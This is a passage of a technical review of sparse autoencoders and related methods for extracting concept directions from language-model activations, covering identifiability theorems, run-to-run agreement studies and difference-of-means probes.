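where σ² is the noise variance and β is the rate of the exponential prior. This is the loss of a standard SAE: a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the code. One step of the derivation is less secure. It replaces the realised topic shares with θ, which is accurate when a parameter κ is large, but the exponential prior requires κ = 1.

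The result explains what the loss means under this model. It is not an identifiability theorem, because it doesn't show that only one W gives the best fit.

The prior doesn't supply pure documents either. If θ is uniform over K topics, a given topic makes up more than half of a document with probability 2^(−(K−1)). This probability is 1/4 for three topics and about 10⁻³⁰ for 100. The SAEs in the main experiments had 3,072 atoms.

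Those experiments used document and image embeddings, not residual-stream activations. To get readable topics, Girrbach and Akata learned a word distribution for each atom and merged similar atoms. They then mixed a word that didn't belong with five of a topic's top words and asked a language model to pick it out. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. On five text collections, with 50 topics, the language model succeeded 54% of the time for the SAE topics and 45% for the best of eight other methods. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. The SAE topics were the second most diverse on text, and several methods produced more diverse topics on images.

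When the judge decided whether a topic suited a particular document, it was right 67% of the time for SAE topics and 62% for the best alternative. But it accepted only 38% of the topics that the SAE had marked as active. Like the coherence scores for word-count models, these results measure only how useful the topics are. Girrbach and Akata conclude that we should see SAE atoms as themes that combine to explain an embedding, rather than as directions for steering.

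### Keeping atoms inside the data

If activations contain pure or nearly pure examples, an SAE could use them directly. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, developed a related method for vision models. An archetypal SAE makes each atom a weighted average of activations, so every atom lies in the convex hull of the data (the set of all such averages), whereas an ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere.

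Separability requires every data point to be a weighted average of the corners, and every corner to be a data point. Classical archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, describes the data as weighted averages of the archetypes and the archetypes as weighted averages of the data. The archetypal SAE also requires its archetypes to be weighted averages of the data, but it reconstructs activations as sums of archetypes with nonnegative weights that don't have to add up to one.

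Suppose formality and positivity have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and nonnegative strengths, and the method uses two atoms that must lie inside the data. If some texts are purely formal and others purely positive, the atoms can reconstruct every text only if they lie along the two axes, so the method finds the right directions. If every text mixes the two concepts, with neither more than four times as strong as the other, the data lie between (4, 1) and (1, 4). The atoms then have to point along these two blends, and the method can't find the true directions because they lie outside the data. With more than two atoms, the extra ones can lie anywhere in between without affecting the reconstruction.

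Finding all the extreme points in a large set of high-dimensional activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first summarise the data as 32,000 cluster averages and build the atoms from those. Averaging moves the candidate corners inwards. A relaxed version compensates by adding a vector of limited length to each atom, so the atom can lie slightly outside the hull of the averages.

Their preprocessing further weakens the comparison with anchor methods. They standardise the activations, which normally includes subtracting the mean. The origin then lies inside the hull, so a short enough atom can point in any direction that the data span. Larger codes can compensate for a short atom, so the constraint alone no longer excludes any direction, although it may still affect which solution training reaches.

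Fel and colleagues tested whether the archetypal SAE recovers known concepts by using collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, with one atom for each object in the set. Since every collage combined four objects, none was a pure example. They scored recovery by how accurately a threshold on one atom's code could tell whether an object was present. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the archetypal SAE reached 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for a standard SAE. If the objects were equally common, always answering "absent" would have scored between 56% and 80%. A code can detect an object accurately even if its atom also contains parts of other objects.

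## When does sparsity single out a set of directions?

SAEs rely on sparsity rather than pure texts. Sparsity is the assumption that a text may express any of thousands of concepts, but only a few at a time. If every activation is exactly a sum of a few atoms, and the atoms occur in enough different combinations, the activations determine the atoms up to order and scale. A recent theorem extends this to approximate sums, but it requires much smaller errors than SAEs trained on language models achieve.

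### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE first gives every atom a score. Its encoder subtracts a bias vector b from the activation h and multiplies the result by a matrix W with one row per atom. A sparsifying step σ then sets most of the scores to zero; the common TopK version keeps only the s largest. The remaining scores form the code c, which the decoder uses to add up atoms:

c = σ(W(h − b)), ĥ = Ac + b.

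The columns of A are the atoms. Training adjusts W, A and b to reduce the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 coordinates. Their dictionaries had 4,096 atoms, and each code used 40 of them.

Apart from the bias, this is the factorisation X = AC with more directions than coordinates. In the earlier examples with two concepts, knowing the directions was enough to determine the strengths. But if 4,096 atoms span 768 dimensions, the equation Ac = h has a 3,328-dimensional set of solutions for every activation. Sparsity therefore has to single out both the dictionary and, even when the dictionary is known, the code for each activation.

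In statistics, finding A and a sparse C from X alone is called dictionary learning. The usual algorithms alternate between optimising the codes C and updating the dictionary A, which is too slow for billions of tokens. An SAE instead computes each code with a single pass through its encoder.

### Is the code unique when the dictionary is known?

The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 can represent the point (2, 1) as twice the first plus the second, or as the first plus √2 times the third. If the atoms stand for formality, positivity and politeness, one code has formality 2 and positivity 1, while the other has formality 1, politeness 1.41 and no positivity. Both codes are exact, nonnegative and use two atoms. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients would favour the second code, because 1 + √2 is less than 3, even if the first had generated the activation.

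Whether two different sparse codes can give the same activation depends on the spark of the dictionary A, which Squires and Ravikumar define as the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms. Suppose two codes c and c′ each have at most s active atoms and give the same activation. Then A(c − c′) = 0, and c − c′ has at most 2s non-zero entries. If the spark is greater than 2s, any 2s atoms are linearly independent, so c − c′ must be zero and the codes are the same.

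In the plane, any two of the three atoms are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are unique because the spark is greater than 2. Codes with two active atoms would need a spark of at least 5 to be unique, and the point (2, 1) shows that uniqueness fails here. Codes with at most s active atoms are not unique for any dictionary whose spark is at most 2s, because we can split a smallest dependent set into two groups of at most s atoms and move one group to the other side of the equation, which gives two codes for one activation.

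In 768 dimensions, any 769 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark cannot exceed 769. Atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution reach this maximum with probability one, which makes codes with up to 384 active atoms unique. But a dictionary that contains both an atom and its negative has a spark of only 2.

A unique sparsest code can still be hard to find. Donoho and Elad (2003) note in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* that finding the sparsest code generally requires a combinatorial search.

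### Is the dictionary unique?

When the dictionary is unknown, we have to find the atoms from the shape of the data. Suppose there are five atoms in four dimensions, any four of them linearly independent, and each activation uses two. The activations then lie on ten planes, one for each pair of atoms. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 only along atom 1, while the planes of two pairs without a common atom meet only at the origin. We can therefore find the atoms as the lines where planes intersect, without assuming that their strengths are statistically independent or non-Gaussian.

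*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proves the classical theorem of this kind. Squires and Ravikumar adapt it to the case where the researcher knows the whole distribution of activations. They assume that h = Ac exactly, that each code has at most s active atoms, and that the spark of A is greater than 2s. They also assume that the distribution of codes covers the entire set of s-sparse vectors, so every combination of s atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, the dictionary is identifiable up to the order and scale of its atoms.

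The condition on combinations is demanding because there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096, and no collection of texts could contain them all. Squires and Ravikumar also point out that the usual SAE model lacks this guarantee because it does not constrain the spark, although a researcher can check a trained dictionary.

### Allowing for reconstruction error

A large spark guarantees unique codes only when the reconstruction is exact. Two atoms that are one degree apart are linearly independent, but replacing one with the other at strength 1 moves the activation by only 0.017. If the reconstruction error is larger than that, we can't tell which of the two is active. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) say that finding sparse representations is in general unstable under noise, but show that stable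 recovery is possible if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

One favourable structure is the restricted isometry property, which Nelson and colleagues take from work by Candès, Romberg and Tao. It requires every sufficiently sparse code to satisfy

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Ac‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖².

The number δ measures how far each small set of atoms is from being orthogonal. For two unit-length atoms, δ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.71 for (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. For all three atoms in the plane, δ is 1, because some non-zero codes give an activation of zero.

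We compare two codes with s active atoms each by applying the inequality to their difference, which has at most 2s active atoms. If both codes reconstruct h to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). This bound is 2.8ε for δ = 0.5 and 20ε for δ = 0.99.

Verifying the property directly is impractical. For codes with 40 active atoms, we would have to check every set of 80 atoms, and a dictionary of 4,096 has about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets.

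### A guarantee that two SAEs will agree

Nelson and colleagues first prove that learning the same dictionary in every run does not guarantee the same codes. For two active atoms, their dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the blends (1, κ) and (κ, 1), where κ is between 0 and 1 and the blends are rescaled to length one. The first two atoms can produce any point in the plane, and so can the last two. With κ = 0.5, for example, the point (1, 1) has strengths of 1 and 1 on the first pair or 0.745 and 0.745 on the second. So for any continuous encoder that uses this dictionary, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs.

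Their abstract says they show theoretically that SAEs are "highly unstable", but this theorem concerns one specially constructed dictionary. In the general version, all the atoms lie in an s-dimensional subspace, so the dictionary could reconstruct only activations close to that subspace.

The positive result replaces the restricted isometry property with a weaker condition, the approximate restricted isometry property. A code's support is the set of atoms active in it. The weaker condition requires the inequality only on unions of two supports that actually occur, not on every set of 2s atoms. The result therefore applies only to the distribution of activations on which the SAEs were trained.

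The theorem compares two SAEs that have the same number of atoms, all of length one, and s active atoms per code. Both SAEs must satisfy six assumptions:

- A1: for any two observed supports S and S′, the isometry constant of S ∪ S′ is at most δ, for some δ < 1.
- A2: for every atom i, there are observed supports S and S′ with S ∩ S′ = {i}. For every pair of atoms i and j, there are disjoint observed supports, one containing i and the other j.
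- A3: the reconstruction error is at most ε everywhere, where ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α/(8√s(α + 2)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²). Also, ε ≤ B, with B as in A5.
- A4: for every observed support S of size s, the active strengths c_S have a positive definite covariance. There are also a set G_S ⊆ ℝˢ of positive volume and a constant κ_S > 0 such that P(c_S ∈ U | S) ≥ κ_S vol(U) for every measurable U ⊆ G_S.
- A5: the activations are bounded, with ‖h‖ ≤ B.
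- A6: the strengths are the least-squares solution on their support.

The constant ζ in A3 measures how much the codes on one support vary. The proof takes s codes that share a support in each of the two SAEs and places their strengths in the first SAE side by side in an s × s matrix. The smallest singular value of that matrix must be at least ζ.

Under these assumptions, one reordering of the atoms, with some signs reversed, matches the two dictionaries. Each atom differs from its match by at most

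2(1 + 2/α)η, where η = 2√s ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)).

The codes also match approximately, and both differences go to zero as ε does. The proof uses the same geometry as the five-atom example. It shows that each subspace of the first SAE lies close to one of the second, then locates each atom where two of these subspaces meet.

A2 requires far fewer combinations than the classical theorem, but it still excludes some plausible relations between concepts. Suppose every text about tennis activates both a tennis atom and a sport atom. Two supports that share tennis then also share sport, so A2 fails. If a_s and a_t are the two atoms and c_s and c_t their strengths,

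c_s a_s + c_t a_t = (c_s − c_t)a_s + c_t(a_s + a_t).

We can therefore replace the tennis atom with a blend of tennis and sport without activating any more atoms. If codes must be nonnegative, this still works as long as sport is always at least as strong as tennis. Nelson and colleagues summarise A2 as "no two concepts always co-occur", but the example violates A2 even if many texts activate sport without tennis.

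A3 also allows only a very small error. The activations in the experiments have length one, so even in the best case, with δ = 0, ζ can hardly exceed one. With 40 active atoms, A3 then allows an error of at most about 0.007. The mean squared errors on Pythia-160M were between 0.148 and 0.179, which correspond to a typical error of about 0.4. This is about 60 times the limit, so the theorem does not cover these SAEs. The value of ζ that the proof guarantees is also much smaller than one, because the calculation divides the volume of G_S by the number of possible supports.

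A4 replaces an earlier assumption that was too weak. The original required only one sufficiently varied batch of codes, but the codes in the batch also have to share a support in the second SAE. Nelson and colleagues found the error after the paper's acceptance, when they translated the proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lean has checked a probability-free version of the revised theorem, which assumes that suitable batches exist instead of deriving their existence from A4. The checked version also shows that the bounds don't require A6 or the second half of A2.

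The theorem's conclusion is about run-to-run identifiability, but its proof compares two decompositions of the same activations, and in principle one of them could be the true one. The theorem would then identify the true directions, provided that they met the same assumptions and there were as many of them as the SAE has atoms. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their SAEs recover the true concepts.

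### Changing the SAE to fit the theory

Nelson and colleagues make two changes to a TopK SAE and call the result an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. The first is to keep the s scores with the largest magnitudes, whether positive or negative, so that one atom can represent both ends of an axis. A standard TopK SAE allows only positive strengths, so its dictionary often contains two nearly opposite atoms for one axis, and any set that contains both has a δ close to 1.

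The second change adds a penalty to the training loss for sets of atoms that are far from orthogonal. For each activation, the penalty takes the 2s atoms with the largest scores before the sparsifying step and averages (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of their matrix of inner products. On Pythia-160M, this measure was 0.183 for the standard SAE and 0.114 for the iSAE. Eighty random atoms in 768 dimensions would give about 79/768, or 0.103.

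A1 can fail even when the average is low, because δ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from one. Suppose two of the 80 atoms are identical and all other pairs are orthogonal. The eigenvalues are then 0, 2 and seventy-eight ones, so the average is only 0.025, but δ is 1 and the codes are not unique. Supporting the paper's claim that learned dictionaries satisfy the approximate isometry condition therefore also requires checking the extreme eigenvalues.

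### Recovering the true features

Two theories from 2025 go beyond agreement between runs and address when an SAE finds the features that generated the activations. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study the SAE with the lowest possible loss in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that activations are linear combinations of the features' directions, and that the true features are independent and identically distributed, each zero with probability q and positive otherwise. The SAE has no bias or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding.

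Cui and colleagues prove that if the directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the true directions are an optimal dictionary. The codes can still be wrong. In one of their examples, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This code reconstructs the activation exactly, with fewer atoms than the true one. No encoder could recover both 1.0 and 0.8, because the activation contains only their difference. Even so, Cui and colleagues treat the result, which they call "feature shrinking", as a failure of the SAE.

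They then prove that full recovery is possible as q approaches one if no two directions have a positive inner product. If the SAE also has exactly as many atoms as there are true features, the optimal dictionary is unique up to order. When only one feature is active, its atom receives the correct score and every other atom receives a score of zero or less, which a ReLU turns into zero.

This requires extreme sparsity. With 4,096 features and q = 0.99, an activation contains 41 features on average. Even at q = 0.99999, about 2% of the activations that contain any feature contain more than one. The theorem therefore assumes that nearly every activation is pure, whereas an anchor method needs only some pure examples for each component. The condition on inner products also limits the number of features, because a d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d non-zero vectors with no positive inner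 product between any two. In 768 dimensions, the theorem allows at most 1,536 features.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows several features to be active at once and many more features than dimensions. The number of active features must stay bounded as the total number of features, n, grows, and strengths must be nonnegative and not too small on average. The paper excludes negative strengths because the opposite of a feature's direction would often mean something different or even contradictory, whereas the iSAE uses one atom for both. The directions must be nearly orthogonal, and features must rarely occur together. For any two features i and j, the share of i's occurrences that also contain j must be much smaller than 1/√n, which is 1.6% for 4,096 features.

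Under these conditions, they prove that the directions are identifiable up to a small error, even if the researcher does not know n. Their definition of identifiability allows the recovered directions to differ from the originals in order and scale. It also allows one direction to be split into several, as long as some nonnegative combination of the pieces points almost exactly along the original.

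They also prove that a modified training algorithm finds the directions, further assuming that the coordinates of those directions are independent Gaussian draws. Each neuron starts with a random weight vector and has a fixed negative bias, so it responds strongly only to activations well aligned with its weights. At each step, the algorithm adds a weighted sum of the activations to the weight vector and rescales the result to length one. Activations that produce a stronger response have more influence on the sum. If the weights are initially closer to one true direction than to the others, activations containing the corresponding feature dominate the sum and pull the weights towards that direction. If the settings are suitable and the features are similarly common, then with high probability every true direction has a closely aligned neuron after a bounded number of steps.

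Chen and colleagues illustrate the co-occurrence condition with 256 simulated features, three active at a time, in 48 dimensions. Recovery dropped sharply as the rate of co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

The theorem requires a very wide network because each neuron learns independently, so every feature needs a well-placed neuron at the start. For 384 features, with three equally strong features per activation and neurons that respond to 1% of activations, the theorem's formula gives roughly 384 million neurons, or a million per feature. The simulations used at most three per feature. Chen and colleagues explain that in ordinary training, once one neuron has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains that feature, so other neurons can learn different ones. Their proof does not use this effect. It also does not determine what the neurons without a matching feature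 represent, so recovery means only that the learned directions include the true ones.

The guarantee applies to this modified algorithm. Chen and colleagues ran a different version on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. That version adjusts the biases during training and divides the neurons into groups with different activation rates.

### Why a simple encoder can miss the best code

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE's encoder may not find the best code. In the plane with three atoms, let h₁ and h₂ be the coordinates of the activation. When (1, 0) is active, its correct strength is h₁ if the other active atom is (0, 1), but h₁ − h₂ if the other is (1, 1)/√2. The encoder computes this strength from one fixed row of W, so it can't compute both.

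This problem affects every dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, if any two atoms can be active together. The strengths can all be exact only if each atom's row of W has an inner product of one with that atom and zero with all the others. WA would then be the identity matrix, whose rank equals the number of atoms. This is impossible because the rank of WA cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

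The encoder can also activate too few atoms. Cui and colleagues give an example with three directions that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, (0, 1), (√3/2, −1/2) and (−√3/2, −1/2), and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged and gives an exact code with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. But their optimal SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which reconstructs the activation with an error of 0.17.

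An encoder that takes several steps can correct for the overlap between atoms. Nelson and colleagues add one to the iSAE, based on a design by Gregor and LeCun. It starts with a code of zero and repeats

c ← σ(Rc + W(h − b))

five times, where R is a learned matrix that adjusts each score for the atoms already active. In the triangle example, with no bias, we can set W = Aᵀ and R = I − AᵀA and use a ReLU for σ. The first step gives 0.3, 0 and 0, and the fifth gives 0.39, 0.19 and 0, which is close to the exact code.

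On artificial data generated from 4,096 random atoms, this encoder reduced the iSAE's mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. On Pythia-160M activations, the error fell only from 0.179 to 0.148, and separate runs agreed less than before. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle, since the new encoder can represent better codes but training does not reliably find the same ones.

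## Do repeated extractions give the same directions?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds usually share many but not all of their atoms. Estimates of the shared fraction range from 30% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the dictionary size, the sparsity rule and the test for whether two atoms match. The theorems on sparse dictionaries don't apply to these SAEs because they require much smaller reconstruction errors, so researchers train the same SAE several times and compare the results.

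### Measuring agreement

The order of a dictionary's atoms is arbitrary, so before comparing two dictionaries we have to match the atoms of one with those of the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) averages the absolute cosines of the pairs, which gives 1 if the dictionaries agree up to order, sign and scale. Other studies measure the fraction of atoms whose cosine with their partner is at least 0.7.

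These scores can diverge. If every atom has a cosine of 0.69 with its partner, the average is 0.69 but the shared fraction is zero. The 0.7 threshold is also lenient, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees. Suppose one dictionary has orthogonal atoms for "blue" and "square", and the other has a single "blue square" atom halfway between them. That atom has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it counts as a match for either.

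Even random dictionaries score above zero, because the pairing selects the best of many candidates. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, but the closest of 16,384 random atoms reaches about 0.15. Chance scores are much higher when there are few dimensions. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6. Song and colleagues used this size in their first artificial test, where TopK SAEs matched the true atoms with a score of 0.97. Standard SAEs, which penalise the sum of the code, scored 0.63, hardly better than chance.

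Chance scores also rise if the atoms share a common component. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activations of Pythia-160M into clusters. The average cosine between the cluster centres was 0.36 before they subtracted the mean activation and 0.002 after.

We compare two codes by matching the atoms and dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. For two random sets of 40 atoms from a dictionary of 4,096, this overlap is about 0.005.

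### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted an atom as shared only if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same atom in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of atoms met this criterion. When they trained nine SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's atoms had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms each, shared 30% of their atoms.

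Song and colleagues found higher agreement on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms had an average cosine of 0.80. Atoms active more than 26,700 times per million tokens averaged 0.96, while those active fewer than 2.4 times averaged 0.51. A language model also judged the explanations of closely matched atoms far more alike than those of poorly matched ones. But Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each kind of SAE, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

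Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, also with 16,384 atoms. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, counting matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Few atoms were near that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Much of the difference between the studies comes from what they measured. Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries than the other two studies and also required the encoders to match. They found that agreement fell when the dictionary had more atoms or each code had more active atoms, and rose with longer training. They note that earlier studies of GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that more than 90% of atoms were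 shared, but used smaller dictionaries and a different sparsity rule.

Findings conflict on how the sparsity rule affects agreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the code agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung mention the suggestion that the studies had different numbers of dead atoms, meaning atoms that never activate. A dead atom gets no training signal from reconstruction error, so it can stay near its random starting point. A method that leaves many dead atoms can therefore get a lower agreement score.

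In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, the atoms that rarely reappeared activated on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable atoms, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing these unstable atoms did less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable atoms differed between runs but spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often produce different axes for the same region, as could happen with the round Gaussian cloud.

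That conclusion needs a comparison with chance because the region is large. The effective dimension of the unstable atoms was 59% to 65% of the full dimension. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Even if every run with a given dictionary size gave the same atoms, another size could give different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 atoms on layer 8 of GPT-2. They inserted atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

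Adding atoms from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to reduce the error when their cosine with every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding more similar atoms tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues could instead replace the smaller SAE's counterparts with these atoms. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they set the threshold at 0.4, so a given cosine doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

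Some atoms in the larger SAEs resembled several atoms in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six atoms can describe a blue square using one atom for blue and one for square. A dictionary of nine atoms can have one for each combination, so only one atom needs to be active. Sparsity favours the nine-atom dictionary, although the six atoms correspond to the concepts that generated the data. A larger dictionary can therefore make it harder to find a separate direction for "blue".

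Leask and colleagues found similar blends in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. The second SAE split an atom for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

### Do the same atoms become active?

Similar dictionaries can still give different codes, so Nelson and colleagues compared both the dictionaries and the codes of their SAEs on Pythia-160M. The last column of the table converts the average overlap into an approximate number of shared active atoms.

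| SAE | Average cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active atoms | Shared active atoms, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 23 |
| TopK with negative strengths allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 31 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 28 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 22 |

Allowing negative strengths gave the most reproducible SAE. Adding the iSAE's penalty on non-orthogonal atoms reduced both measures of agreement. The five-step encoder reduced them further, to below those of an ordinary TopK SAE.

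The penalty did yield dictionaries that allow more consistent codes, but the SAE's own encoder did not produce those codes. Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a sparse code by adding one atom at a time. With this algorithm, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472.

These effects depend on the data. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap of the SAE's own codes from 0.524 to 0.585. On artificial data with independent random atoms, the five-step encoder raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.997. A method that works almost perfectly when the data are sparse sums of atoms can therefore fail on a language model.

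### Agreement from a shared starting point

Archetypal SAEs, which build their atoms from averages of activations, have some of the highest reported agreement between runs. On DINOv2, Fel and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.927 for the relaxed version, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs.

Brzozowski and Chung attribute this result to initialization. Every run set its starting atoms to the same cluster averages, so the runs began with identical dictionaries. The TopK SAEs started from different random dictionaries.

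Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M from random starting points to separate the effect of the archetypal constraint from that of the starting point. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine similarity between an atom and its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.65 for archetypal SAEs and 0.83 for TopK SAEs (cosine distances of 0.35 and 0.17), so the constraint did not help the runs converge on the same directions. This test used a language model, so it does not show how much the constraint contributes on DINOv2, a vision model.

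The cosines on DINOv2 may also be too high because of a shared mean. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the activations, but Brzozowski and Chung found no centring or standardisation in the public code. The archetypal dictionary's reported stable rank, which is the total squared length of its atoms divided by the largest amount along any one direction, was 5.89, compared with 141.6 for the TopK dictionary. One direction therefore accounted for 17% of the archetypal dictionary's squared length and 0.7% of the TopK dictionary's, which is consistent with a shared component in the archetypal dictionary.

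If a fixed starting point is part of the method, anyone who follows the same procedure will get the same answer. This agreement isn't evidence that the activations favour that dictionary over others, because fixing the random seed of an ordinary SAE would also make repeated runs agree.

### Do directions rotate between layers?

A difference of class means is highly reproducible at a single layer but can change considerably between layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this change for 17 concepts in 29 language models, using about 250 pairs of texts per concept. For each model and concept, Henry divided the network into zones of consecutive layers, each containing a peak in how well the two classes separate. The directions at the start and end of a zone had an average absolute cosine of 0.285, compared with an expected 0.01 to 0.04 for unrelated random directions in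 models of these widths.

Henry estimated the noise by computing the direction separately from each half of the texts. In seven models, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.970. But this test used the layer where the classes separate most clearly, and directions at the start of a zone can be much noisier. Noise alone would explain the result only if the two directions computed at the start of a zone had a cosine of about 0.04, assuming no noise at the end. The direction at the start would then be almost entirely noise, which Henry considers unlikely but did not test.

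The average also depends on how the method divides the network, because a direction can change more across a longer zone. Henry, an independent researcher, is the sole author of both this paper and *The Concept Allocation Zone*, which defines the zones. The current version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* withdraws several claims made in the first version, and the result still needs independent replication.

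Even without noise, the cosine can be low because the model has added to an encoding rather than replaced it. Suppose the class means differ by a vector of length 1 at the start of a zone, and the layers add a difference of length 3.4 at right angles to it. The cosine between the old and new directions is then 0.28, although the original difference is still present in full. A probe along the old direction could still work if the other variation along it had not grown too much. To distinguish replacement from addition, we would need to test the old direction on the later activations.

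In either case, the rotation means that a direction from one layer may be a poor choice for reading or steering another layer, but not that the direction within a single layer is ambiguous.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

Two runs may return different dictionaries because many dictionaries fit equally well, or because the optimisation is poor. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, and a better training method might reach the same optimum every time.

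Two runs can also disagree when both have found close matches for the true directions. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 atoms to represent 80 true directions. The best matches to the true directions had an average cosine of 0.95, but the score between runs was only 0.77 because the surplus atoms differed. This is a reason to look for the atoms that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from recurring atoms, and after brief further training these reconstructed activations almost as well as the originals.

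But an atom can also recur because the runs share a bias. According to Paulo and Belrose, all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, used the same random seed. They suspect that this helps explain an earlier finding that atoms match between adjacent layers.

Labels can also introduce a shared bias. Henry found that about 72% of the text pairs for one concept, exfiltration, were originally labelled backwards. At that rate, the expected difference of means is −0.44 times the correct one. Directions from two halves of the data could still agree closely while both pointed the wrong way, and Henry's absolute cosines would not reveal the error.

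An atom can have a convincing explanation without being reproducible. One atom in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to definite articles and other words common in legal language. Its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting where the atom was active, but the atom's similarity to its partner in the other run was 0.27.

A 2025 study by Heap and co-authors, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that SAEs can produce plausible explanations even when trained on randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing. An untrained transformer would also be a useful control for agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. If they agree as closely on an untrained transformer as on a trained one, the text and the architecture can explain their agreement, without any concepts that the model has learned.

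## Can labels, paired texts or steering tests single out a direction?

A direction that reappears in every run could still represent either formality or something that usually accompanies it. Labels and paired texts can distinguish the two if the texts include enough cases in which the other concepts vary separately from formality. Steering tests are weaker evidence, because very different vectors can produce the same behavioural score.

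### What a difference of means picks up

Suppose an activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ plus unrelated variation. Here d₁ is the direction for formality, d₂ is the direction for politeness, and each z is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If 80% of formal texts are polite but only 20% of informal ones are, the formal texts average d₁ + 0.8d₂ and the informal ones 0.2d₂. The difference of means is therefore

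d₁ + 0.6d₂.

If the two directions are orthogonal and equally long, this blend is 31 degrees from d₁. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the blend more precise. Steering with this vector adds politeness along with formality.

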